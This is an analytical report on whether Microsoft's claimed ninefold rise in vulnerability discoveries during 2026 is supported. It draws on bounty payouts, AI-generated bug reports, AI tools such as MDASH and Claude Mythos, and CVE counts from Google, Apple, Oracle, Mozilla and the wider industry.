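| 2025–26 | 2,531 | 562 | Over $20 million | $7,900 |

Eligible reports had grown by only 16% in the four years before this jump. Most of the new growth came from more people taking part. The number of researchers Microsoft paid rose 63% from the year before, while the average number of eligible reports per researcher rose only from 4.3 to 4.5.

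The average payment per report fell by about a third. eSecurity Planet suggests that AI lets more people into bug hunting and brings in more reports of simpler flaws. Wider bounty rules introduced in December 2025 explain some of the fall. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, they brought in more than 300 extra reports and cost Microsoft more than $800,000. That is roughly $2,700 per report. Without those reports, the average payment would still have dropped to about $8,600, and the number of eligible reports would still have risen by about 52%.

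The 72% rise is much smaller than the one Weston claimed, but it doesn't necessarily contradict him, because the two figures cover different periods and different reports. The bounty year ended on 30 June, so only its last three months came after March. The 72% figure also leaves out reports that Microsoft rejected and flaws that its own staff found.

A rough calculation shows that the bounty figures are compatible with very fast growth in the spring. If eligible reports arrived at the previous year's average rate of 122 a month from July 2025 to March 2026, the remaining 1,429 arrived from April to June, at 476 a month, or 3.9 times the earlier rate. If the rate had instead doubled every six weeks from the middle of March, the pace Weston gave in his August keynote, the year would have ended with about 2,200 eligible reports, which is 50% more than the year before but still below the real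 total.

The figures don't prove a ninefold rise, because some of the increase may have come before April. Microsoft said that submissions rose noticeably in the second half of its bounty year, a period that began in January, and Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says that the company partly credited AI. If some of the extra reports arrived from January to March, fewer of them arrived from April to June.

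The yearly total makes it very unlikely that eligible reports were already averaging nine times their earlier level from April to June. There were 122 a month before the rise, so nine times that level would have meant about 3,300 in those three months alone, more than Microsoft counted in the whole year. If all reports had already risen ninefold by then, the share that earned a bounty must have fallen by more than half. A gradual rise that reached ninefold later in the year fits the figures better.

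The number of CVEs is also a poor measure of how many reports from outsiders were valid. By BleepingComputer's counts, Microsoft published about 1,380 CVEs over the same twelve months. That is just over half the number of eligible bounty reports, even though the CVEs include flaws that Microsoft's own staff found. Many of the reports without a CVE presumably concerned cloud services, where a fix often gets no CVE. Others may have been waiting for a fix at the end of June.

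### Mistaken and duplicate reports

A language model can write a fluent technical report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone usually has to read it before rejecting it. The developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, had this problem. They once received seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions*. In late January 2026 they announced that they were ending their bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, said he wanted to "reduce the noise". When AI can write a report with little effort, a bounty makes it worth sending even one that is unlikely to be accepted, and ending the payments removes that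 incentive.

Much richer organisations have had the same problem. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google plans an update in early 2027. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

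Duplicates are harder to discourage, because the people who send them have found something real. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, say that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". They now handle fixes for such bugs in public but keep the instructions for triggering them private, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026). Most messages to their private security list describe real but ordinary bugs, sent by people who don't know which attacks the kernel is supposed to withstand.

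All these reports take time to sort, and they are getting longer. Google says the average report to its bounty programme has tripled in length, as AI agents now write reports as well as find flaws. A triage team that receives nine times as many reports could therefore have much more than nine times as much to read.

AI-assisted reports can also be good. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, describes how Microsoft researchers used MDASH on the Linux kernel and sent its developers 59 reports, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. If each CVE came from a separate report, at least 56% of the reports described a confirmed vulnerability. Google's experience probably differed largely because of who checks the AI's findings before sending them. A flaw can also be real when AI wrote the report. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told CyberScoop that AI had probably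 helped find or report the flaws Microsoft fixed in May, even if it only wrote the submission.

Bounty platforms are now using AI to sort reports too. Ng reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, and has begun checking researchers' identities. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, says AI handles 70% of its triage without human help. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, filter reports more crudely, by requiring anyone who wants a bounty to permanently destroy one unit of the network's currency for each report, even if it turns out to be a duplicate.

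Automatic sorting also makes mistakes. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested several language models, including GPT-5, on bounty reports. They were accurate overall but accepted too many invalid reports, and did better when given a list of common reasons for rejection. Today's models are probably better at this. The study also found that researchers with a high reputation got more favourable decisions than unknown ones for nearly identical reports. That could matter at Microsoft if many of the researchers behind the recent growth are newcomers.

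It is uncertain how far this applies to MSRC, because Microsoft doesn't give a rejection rate. Microsoft wrote in May that findings "tend to be higher quality" by the time they reach its engineers, but those findings had already been through automated checks. A company that pays up to $250,000 for a flaw surely attracts many speculative reports. If the valid share had halved since March, a ninefold rise in reports would still mean 4.5 times as many valid ones, before removing duplicates.

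### Microsoft's rules for a "Complete" report

Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft has rated each report to its bounty programmes as either Complete or Not Complete. A Complete report can earn a larger bounty. It must include, in the first submission:

- clear steps for reproducing the problem, and a reliable proof of concept with nothing unnecessary in it
- the type of vulnerability and the affected product version, plus the component where relevant
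- an accurate technical analysis, with the underlying cause as far as the researcher can establish it
- what an attacker would need, and what they could achieve
- any further evidence that Microsoft requires for that kind of flaw

The old system had three levels. A medium-quality report needed a reliable proof of concept, and only a high-quality one also needed a detailed and correct analysis, according to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*. A typical medium-quality report would now be rated Not Complete. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had already introduced a "complete" rating in its bounty for the .NET programming platform.

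Microsoft says it rates reports because its staff can assess a flaw faster when they don't have to write back for missing details, and because the ratings give researchers a clearer idea of what will affect their payment. The rating doesn't measure a flaw's severity, and a Complete report can still fail to qualify for a bounty.

Whatever Microsoft's reasons, asking for a proof of concept is sensible when AI has made convincing text easy to produce. Staff can run the proof of concept to see whether it works. The Linux developers reason similarly, and treat a report as doubtful if its demonstration fails or the AI tool can't produce one.

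The new rules probably had little effect on the number Weston gave ynet. They had been in force for less than six weeks, and they change what Microsoft pays for a report but don't stop anyone from sending one. Microsoft still says in its bounty FAQ that it will make reasonable efforts to clarify incomplete submissions. The rules don't prevent duplicates either, since ten researchers can each write a Complete report about the same flaw.

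### The dispute with Nightmare Eclipse

Chaotic Eclipse, the researcher who published flaws without warning Microsoft, also uses the name Nightmare Eclipse. According to *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the researcher accuses Microsoft of mishandling the reports, ignoring appeals, withholding bounties, deleting the researcher's account and breaking earlier agreements.

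Microsoft objects to researchers publishing details of flaws without warning because this puts its customers at risk. Under its bounty rules, researchers who do this may lose their payment and the right to take part in future programmes. Microsoft has also threatened legal action against people who publish unfixed flaws, and then had to respond to a backlash, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounties in Past Year*.

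The allegations are hard to judge without the correspondence between the two sides. Microsoft's point about risk is strong even if every complaint is true, because the people exposed to attack had no part in the dispute. But a company that relies on private reports needs researchers to believe it will treat them fairly, and threatening to sue is unlikely to convince them.

Microsoft has since fixed at least one of the flaws. Harper notes in *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes* that the July release patched a Windows Defender flaw that the researcher had named RoguePlanet. Adam Barnett of Rapid7 thought that a BitLocker fix in the same release probably addressed another, called GreatXML.

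Cases like these are far too few to affect a ninefold rise. But if more researchers lost patience with MSRC and published their findings directly, the number of reports could fall while the danger to users grew.

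## How much of the rise is due to AI?

AI is probably behind most of the rise in confirmed flaws, at least since July. Microsoft hasn't published the breakdown that would prove it, so outsiders have to rely on dates, an internal count that reporters obtained, and how little of the rise other explanations can account for.

### The models and the month of March

Weston was probably thinking of Anthropic's Claude Mythos when he told ynet that frontier models had begun to show advanced cyber capabilities in March. Fortune reported that month that Anthropic was testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use a preview version to defend their software. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s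 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic kept the model from everyone else to give the industry time to prepare. By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

So hardly any outside researchers could have used Mythos in March. Yet in mid-April Dustin Childs wrote that the number of reports reaching his programme at the security company TrendAI had "essentially tripled", according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. If AI was responsible, as he suspected, the people sending those reports were mostly using models that anyone could get. March is therefore a reasonable rough date for a change that involved several models, but the release of Mythos can't have started it.

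By early June, OpenAI had followed Mythos with Daybreak (Security Point Break, 2026). On 27 July, Suleyman and Gallot (2026) announced Microsoft's own security model in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*. They said it delivered top performance at half the cost of leading models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026), it handles about 90% of the work inside MDASH, Microsoft's flaw-finding system, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10%. Microsoft announced the model 13 days after July's record release, so it probably did not cause that jump. It may have helped in the autumn, since at half the cost the same budget would cover about twice as much code.

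Mythos fits the July jump much better. Microsoft had access by April, but its engineers needed time to write and test fixes, and the model was finding flaws faster than they could fix them. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May. A slide showed that in April Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. That is 231 flaws in one product, while Microsoft's entire April release fixed about 165.

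Some of the 231 may have been duplicates or needed no CVE. But Microsoft made the slide for its own engineers, not for customers, and it is the best public evidence that a single model could multiply the number of known flaws. Other Glasswing members had similar results. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws across roughly 50 partners by the start of June. That average of at least 200 each makes it less likely that Microsoft's SharePoint count was a fluke. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

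### Microsoft's changing explanation

In April, Microsoft predicted that AI would lead it to find more flaws and more kinds of flaws. That month's release was twice the size of March's, but a spokesperson told CRN that it did "not reflect a significant increase in AI‑driven discoveries". The company credited an Anthropic researcher using Claude with finding one flaw.

There were at least two more. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* listed 16 flaws that its staff had found with MDASH, and said that two of them, both critical, had been fixed in April. Three flaws out of about 165 is still a small share, so the spokesperson's statement holds up reasonably well. The doubling from March to April may not need a special explanation, because the number of fixes also more than doubled between those months in 2025. Alternatively, some outside researchers may have used AI without mentioning it.

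On 12 May Microsoft wrote that the growth was "not driven by any one model or any one change". It listed better automation, more researchers taking part and wider use of AI, both inside the company and outside. This is believable as a description of several years of growth in reports, but it was a poor guide to the coming months. Mythos had already found the 231 SharePoint flaws by then, and most of the fixes were presumably still to come.

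By 9 July, five days before the record release, Microsoft had changed its emphasis. Its *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) told customers to expect more fixes in each release because AI was helping defenders find more flaws. But Microsoft still didn't say how many of July's 622 fixes came from AI tools, as The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month* pointed out. The correlation with AI use that Weston mentioned in August is weak evidence by itself, since anything else that grew steadily from March to August would also correlate with the increase. In October, Microsoft credited large language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), and it credited AI again in November.

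These statements are consistent if the flaws AI found took two or three months to reach Patch Tuesday. Still, the later explanation is convenient, because a company that has just fixed a record number of flaws would much rather tell customers that it is searching better than that its code has got worse.

Some evidence supports the explanation that suits Microsoft, that AI is exposing existing flaws. In May, Microsoft wrote that AI was finding more problems, mostly of well-understood kinds, in code its staff had already studied closely. If careless new code were causing the rise, the flaws should be concentrated in recently written parts of Windows. Microsoft could easily check this because it knows when its engineers wrote each line.

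### What MDASH can do

MDASH is the best-documented case of AI finding flaws in Microsoft's software. Its agents are AI programs with narrow jobs, and they run on several models. Some examine source code and propose possible flaws. Others argue for and against each proposal, with one playing a sceptical developer. The system then merges duplicates, and a final group of agents tries to confirm that the remaining proposed flaws are real.

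Taesoo Kim, who leads the work, says in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that a general-purpose agent catches more than half of the flaws, but that these are relatively shallow. The specialist agents look for particular kinds of flaw that the general-purpose one would miss.

Microsoft published four test results in May:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 21 flaws planted in a sample driver (software that controls a device) | All 21 found, no false alarms |
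| 28 past MSRC cases in one Windows component | 96% found |
| 7 past MSRC cases in another | 100% found |
| CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software | 88.45% reproduced |

Microsoft uses the sample driver in job interviews and has never published it, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. But the test was only one run on one small program.

The past cases are more realistic because Microsoft had confirmed each of them as a real flaw in Windows, but there are few of them. A system that finds only 65% of such flaws would still get seven out of seven about one time in 20. Microsoft also designed its specialist agents by studying past flaws and their fixes, which would inflate the scores if the test cases were among them. The company cautions that the results don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

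iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* noted that Microsoft gave neither MDASH's false-alarm rate on real code nor the number of candidate flaws the tool had proposed before arriving at its 16. If there were 20 candidates, the tool saves experts a great deal of time, but if there were 2,000, the experts may have done much of the work themselves.

Microsoft emphasized its CyberGym score most, which was about five points ahead of the next entry. The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* (2026) called the comparison misleading because it set an entire system against individual models, which would probably also score higher with similar software around them. That is a fair objection to any claim that Microsoft had the best AI. CyberGym also supplies a description of each flaw, so a high score shows that a system can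 reproduce known flaws, which is easier than discovering new ones.

If the objection is right and the surrounding software accounts for much of the system's performance, then some of the rise is due to ordinary engineering and not to better models. Microsoft tried to separate the two in a follow-up, *Beyond the benchmark*. It first improved the system while keeping the same models, and the score rose from 88.45% to 96.5%. (The 96.5% counts any crash, including crashes from flaws other than the intended one, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable.) Then it tried newer models on the 52 tasks that MDASH still failed, and they solved between 19 and 23 of them, depending on the combination. Better engineering and better models both helped, at least on a benchmark.

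By August MDASH was fourth on CyberGym with 91.0%, according to TrendAI (2026), whose own system was first. TrendAI said every competitor near the top used the same frontier models. TrendAI also has a product to promote, but its ranking included systems from a Chinese university and several security companies. Evidently a system like MDASH didn't require anything unique to Microsoft, and outside researchers could build something comparable. AI is therefore a plausible cause of their reports as well as of Microsoft's own finds.

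Real flaws are better evidence than any of these scores. MDASH's list includes 14 of the roughly 137 flaws Microsoft fixed in May, or about 10%, plus two it had fixed in April. In June Microsoft listed ten more, about 5% of that month's total. These lists are far too short to explain the growth up to June, though they may leave out flaws that Microsoft's staff found with other AI tools.

MDASH had a bigger role by July, when Microsoft described a dedicated cloud system for running it across Windows. Fixes tripled that month. The timing suggests that MDASH contributed to the increase, but that isn't enough to confirm it without a count of the vulnerabilities MDASH found after June.

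Microsoft mostly evaluates its own tool, MDASH, but Linux is an exception. Weston said in August that MDASH had found more than 200 flaws in the Linux kernel, CIO Dive reported. The 38 fixes that Zhang counted had to satisfy Linux's own developers, who have no reason to favor Microsoft.

### Two thirds of a year's finds in a month or two

Weston also told ynet that within one or two months, MDASH had found about 66% as many vulnerabilities as "we" found in all of the previous year. That is about four times the previous year's monthly rate if it took two months, or about eight times if it took one.

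He didn't say who "we" were, and the number of flaws involved depends almost entirely on that:

- **Everyone who reports flaws to Microsoft.** The company fixed about 1,140 flaws in 2025, so 66% would be roughly 750.
- **Microsoft's own staff.** The company hasn't said how many flaws they found in 2025. If it was 300, MDASH found about 200.
- **One team, or one part of Windows.** The number could then be very small. The 16 flaws that Microsoft announced in May would be two thirds of just 24.

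Weston made the remark right after turning to Microsoft's internal efforts, so the first reading is the least natural. His next sentence points towards the third. He said the flaws were in the core of Windows networking rather than marginal, and that Microsoft would have paid outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars for them. The 16 flaws in May were in Windows networking and authentication. The match could be a coincidence, and he may have meant a later and larger set. But it would be a mistake to quote the 66% as if it meant 750 flaws.

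A new tool's first months are also unusual. Windows contains decades of old code, and the first thorough search with a better method will turn up long-standing flaws. A second search of the same code should find fewer, unless the models have improved. So even if the 66% is exact, multiplying it by six or twelve won't give a yearly total.

### Bounties, contests and effort

The other explanations describe real changes, but most of those changes were too small or came at the wrong time to explain the rise. In December 2025 Microsoft introduced a bounty rule called "In Scope by Default". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft will expand bug bounties*, any critical flaw with a direct and demonstrable effect on Microsoft's online services now qualifies for payment, even if the flaw is in another company's code or in a product that had no bounty before. Microsoft also revised or widened its bounties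 for Windows, Copilot, Defender and several other products during 2025.

Microsoft's wider bounty rules, which pay for more kinds of flaw, account for more than 300 of the roughly 1,060 extra reports that earned a bounty in the year to June 2026. But the rules took effect three months before March, Weston's starting point, so his baseline already includes some of their effect. They also concern online services, whose flaws often get no CVE. They can therefore explain very little of the thousands of extra flaws that Microsoft fixed from April to November.

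Microsoft also encourages research through Zero Day Quest, a bug-hunting contest. A contest can produce a burst of reports, which could distort a comparison between two months if it fell in one of them, but it wouldn't normally keep the total high for most of a year.

Better automation at Microsoft doesn't bring in more reports from outsiders. It could explain part of the autumn's growth in fixes, if engineers were working through flaws they had known about since the spring.

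Extra effort is the hardest cause to separate from AI. Kim joined Microsoft about six months before his interview, with members of Team Atlanta, which had won a US government contest for systems that find and repair flaws. All full-time employees can now run MDASH from their laptops, and Kim described "exhaustively scanning" software across the company. At the meeting ProPublica described, a manager urged engineers to find as much as they could with Mythos before 31 May, when he expected the rest of the world to have caught up. With that many people looking, Microsoft would have found more flaws whatever tools they had.

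Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI triples the flaws a person finds in an hour and that Microsoft triples the hours. The total rises from one to nine, while either change alone would have raised it to three. Of the eight units of growth, two come from AI alone, two from the extra hours alone, and four from the two combined. Someone could reasonably attribute anything from a quarter to three quarters of the rise to AI, depending on how many of those four units they credit to it.

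In Microsoft's case the higher end is more reasonable, because AI prompted much of the effort. Managers don't normally ask engineers to spend two weeks searching for as many old flaws as possible. They did this time because Mythos made the search productive and they feared attackers would soon have something similar.

### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful thing Microsoft could publish is a monthly count of reports and confirmed flaws, broken down by who found them and whether AI made the discovery. It already has much of this data for its own staff. It would have to ask outside researchers, and the question should distinguish using a model to discover a flaw from using one to write it up. Researchers might hide their use of AI if they thought MSRC would take their reports less seriously because of it.

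A count still wouldn't show what people would have found without AI. For that, Microsoft could rerun MDASH on an old version of Windows with a model from early 2025 and the same computing budget. The number of flaws that today's models find and the older one misses would measure how much the models have improved. Running today's models on last year's computing budget would measure the effect of spending more. According to Microsoft, switching models in MDASH takes one configuration change, so the tests would mainly require computing time.

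For outside reports, the best comparison would follow the same researchers over time. If people who sent Microsoft two valid reports a month in 2025 now send ten, better tools are the likely reason. If they still send two and the growth comes from newcomers, AI may still be responsible, because it lets less experienced people find flaws, but bigger bounties and publicity could also explain the growth. Microsoft could then ask the newcomers whether they would have found anything without AI.

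## Do other software makers see the same rise?

Weston told ynet that Apple and Google had recorded similar trends, and that people were now discovering five to nine times as many vulnerabilities as at the start of 2026. Google's figures for its Chrome browser support him. Apple's suggest a smaller rise, perhaps three- to fivefold. Across all software makers, four times as many CVEs were published in October as in January, slightly below his range.

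### Google

Google fixed 433 flaws in one July update to Chrome, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to Business Standard (2026). That is a 39-fold rise, but two updates are a poor basis for a growth rate because Chrome updates vary widely in size. Chrome 149, a major new version released on 2 June, fixed 429 flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026). Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists only 28 fixes for a routine update later that month. Krebs on Security reported that Google fixed 213 flaws in one November update and nine in the next.

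Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable. Cyber Daily (2026) reports 194 Chrome CVEs in 2025, or about 16 a month. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) counts 252 from January to April 2026, or 63 a month. That summer, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026).

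Those two versions came out about four weeks apart, so Google was fixing roughly 536 flaws a month. That is 33 times the 2025 rate, so the 39-fold figure was fairly close as a year-on-year comparison, though largely by luck. The monthly rate was about 8.5 times that of the first four months of 2026, which is closer to the baseline Weston used.

The pace may have eased a little since. Google fixed at least 426 flaws in November, nearly seven times the early-2026 rate. That total combines the two updates that Krebs on Security mentions with the 204 fixes in Chrome 158 that Arntz (2026) reported in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*. Google fixed another 229 on 1 December, according to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026).

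Some of Chrome's growth could come from a change in what Google publishes. Gamblin attributes the increase up to April to Google disclosing flaws more often. The Hacker News' *Three Recent Chrome Releases Fix 1,442 Flaws* (2026) reports that Google now says it publicly documents every security bug that reaches the finished browser, whoever found it. If Google used to fix some of the bugs it found itself without giving each one a CVE, the older totals are too low.

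Google itself reported 401 of the 433 flaws in the July update and 349 of the 370 in Chrome 151. Outsiders found the other 32 of July's flaws. If outsiders also found all 11 flaws in the update a year earlier, their finds about tripled, and if they found half of those 11, their finds rose about sixfold. So Chrome's total is a fair comparison for Weston's ninefold figure only if his figure includes flaws that Microsoft's own staff and AI tools found.

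But outsiders still find some of the worst flaws. One researcher at Anthropic reported ten of the 21 critical flaws that Google fixed on 1 December.

### Apple

Apple lists the flaws it fixes in each update but doesn't appear to publish a total for the year. Other people's counts of its main updates do show a clear rise:

| Apple updates, 2026 | Flaws fixed | Counted by |
|---|---:|---|
| May | 84 | SANS Internet Storm Center |
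| July | 187 | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| August | 108 | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| September | Over 260 | Antipov |
| 26 October | At least 329 | Mendes |

SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything* called the May number "about average" for Apple, so May is a reasonable baseline. October's total, from Mendes (2026), *Apple addressed 329 unique security vulnerabilities across today’s updates*, is 3.9 times as large. In the September count, from Antipov (2026), *Абсолютный антирекорд компании Apple. 260+ уязвимостей и почти вся экосистема под патчами*, more than 200 of the flaws were in macOS, the operating system on Apple's computers.

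Adding the August count to the counts from Apple's earlier updates may count many flaws twice. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches iOS and macOS*, 87 of the 108 flaws in the August count affected only iOS 18, an older version of the iPhone software, and Apple may already have fixed many of them in newer versions.

For the iPhone alone, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Apple iOS 26 and iPadOS 26* (Cybersecurity Help, 2026) lists 41 flaws for February's update, and *iOS 27 Fixes 126 Security Flaws, Including 20 Kernel Issues* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists 126 for September's. That is about three times as many, but September's update was the year's major new version, iOS 27, while February's was an ordinary update. The comparison between Chrome's updates has the same weakness.

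A calculation over several months gives a slightly higher multiple. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh) counted 284 Apple CVEs in the first half of 2026, or 47 a month. Excluding the 87 old flaws, the updates from July to October fixed about 800, or 200 a month, which is 4.2 times the earlier rate.

These figures support Weston's looser statement that Apple has seen a similar trend, if "similar" means only that the number has gone up sharply, but none of them supports a five- to ninefold rise. He may also have heard from Apple about the reports it receives, which could have risen faster than its fixes.

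### Oracle, Mozilla and SAP

Oracle, which makes databases and business software, fixed 4.7 times as many flaws in its July 2026 update (1,449) as in its July 2025 update (309), according to figures in Business Standard. The true rise could be larger, because Oracle's main security updates were quarterly in 2025, whereas Business Standard describes the 2026 one as monthly. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) shows a 5.3-fold rise in Oracle's CVEs, from 376 in one three-month period to 1,997 in the next. The July update probably supplied most of the 1,997, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

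Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had the most sudden jump. According to Cyber Daily, Mozilla fixed 61 security bugs in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, and it credited the April jump to its work with Anthropic's Mythos. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) says 271 of Mozilla's fixes went into Firefox 150.

Yet Gamblin counted only 176 Mozilla CVEs from January to April, up from 73 in the same months of 2025. Mozilla must have covered many bugs with one CVE, or fixed some without assigning any, so CVEs grew only 2.4-fold in a year even though fixes rose nearly sevenfold in two months. For the same reason, the "almost 100" CVEs that Krebs on Security reports for Firefox 160 in November don't show that Mozilla is finding fewer bugs than in April.

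SAP, the German business-software company, has seen a smaller rise. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it fixed 43 flaws in November, its largest monthly release ever and twice its average for 2026. That average includes the busy months, so the rise since January may be somewhat bigger.

| Maker | Earlier figure | Later figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Google (Chrome) | 63 CVEs a month, January–April 2026 | About 536 fixes a month, Chrome 149 and 150 | 8.5 |
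| Mozilla (Firefox) | 61 fixes, February 2026 | 423 fixes, April 2026 | 6.9 |
| Oracle | 309 fixes, July 2025 | 1,449 fixes, July 2026 | 4.7 |
| Apple | 47 CVEs a month, January–June 2026 | About 200 fixes a month, July–October 2026 | 4.2 |
| SAP | About 21 fixes, average month in 2026 | 43 fixes, November 2026 | 2.0 |

The order of this table is only rough, since the companies count different things over different periods. But the table shows that Microsoft is far from alone in seeing a rise, and that only some large makers saw a fivefold to ninefold one.

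### The whole industry

The US National Vulnerability Database, a government catalog that adds analysis to CVE entries, had recorded 45,207 flaws for 2026 by 27 July, Business Standard reported. That was close to its total for all of 2025, which The Hacker News gives as 49,920. By November about 95,000 CVEs had appeared. The date the total passed 100,000 depends on who is counting. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck on 13 November, but 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for 2025 was 48,150.

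So the yearly total has roughly doubled, which sounds like a contradiction of Weston's claim. But a yearly total combines the busy autumn with the much quieter months before it. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) are a better test:

| Month | CVEs published, all makers | Multiple of January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 4,235 | 1.0 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
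| March 2026 | 5,923 | 1.4 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 1.8 |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 17,004 | 4.0 |

Another 12,087 flaws appeared in the first three weeks of November, at about October's daily rate. The number of the most serious flaws, those with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10, grew about as fast as the rest. It rose 4.2-fold, from 2,035 in January to 8,491 in October.

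However, Weston spoke about discoveries, and a flaw may get a CVE months after its discovery, or never. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a study by Google's threat-intelligence researchers, who noted that cloud companies often fix AI-discovered flaws without requesting a CVE. A fivefold rise in discoveries is therefore easy to believe. A ninefold rise across the industry would mean that people are finding about 38,000 flaws a month, more than twice as many as appear in the catalog.

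The same study found that monthly disclosures only doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, while Epoch AI's counts from the same catalog nearly tripled over those months.

Few people expected so many CVEs in the autumn. In February FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 59,427 for the year, with a range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June it raised its forecast to about 66,000, and the real total passed that in September. In May, Gamblin forecast 5,784 CVEs for October, about a third of the number that appeared.

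### Why the large makers grew faster

Much of the CVE catalog concerns products from small companies and volunteer projects, where growth has been slower. Poleg, in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, counted the high-severity and critical flaws that twenty large makers published in July, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Oracle. Subtracting them from Epoch AI's totals gives a rough figure for everyone else:

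| High-severity and critical flaws | July 2025 | July 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twenty large makers | 496 | 3,066 | 6.2 |
| Everyone else | 1,171 | 2,356 | 2.0 |
| All makers | 1,667 | 5,422 | 3.3 |

The two sources may assign severity slightly differently, but that can't explain such a wide gap. The number of flaws at the large makers rose sixfold, which is within Weston's range. Those flaws were only 30% of the total at the start, so the number across the whole industry rose much less.

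Access to AI is a likely reason for the gap. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were all using Mythos by the spring through Project Glasswing, and large companies can also pay engineers to check and fix the flaws a model finds. A volunteer who maintains a small program may have neither the model nor the time. If so, many flaws in smaller products have yet to be found.

Changes in cataloging also make the industry's growth since January look smaller than it was. In early 2026, GitHub was working through a large backlog of security advisories that had no CVE numbers. Gamblin found that it published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, and that this increase alone accounted for more than half of the industry's year-over-year growth. These were mostly old flaws, so they raised the early-2026 baseline without adding discoveries.

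Gamblin concluded in May that this was not a "vulnerability explosion", which was a fair reading of the data through April. But the monthly total has tripled since then, and GitHub would have had to increase its output more than tenfold to explain that increase. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck now thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the volume.

Linux is another reason to be careful with industry totals. It ranks first on Kroah-Hartman's list, with 2,308 CVEs in the first half of 2026, compared with Microsoft's 843. But the Linux kernel team assigns CVEs to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", as Jericho (2026) explains in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*. The higher count is therefore weak evidence about which system is safer.

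### Firms that receive reports about other companies' products

Fixes and CVEs are only indirect evidence of the number of reports. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative is a closer match for MSRC because it also receives reports from outside researchers. Dustin Childs wrote in an April blog post, quoted by CRN, that submissions had tripled, and submissions are the same kind of count as Weston's.

Childs didn't say when the increase began or how many of the submissions were valid. The programme doesn't seem to have released a newer figure. A threefold rise by April could have become ninefold by November, but it could equally have levelled off.

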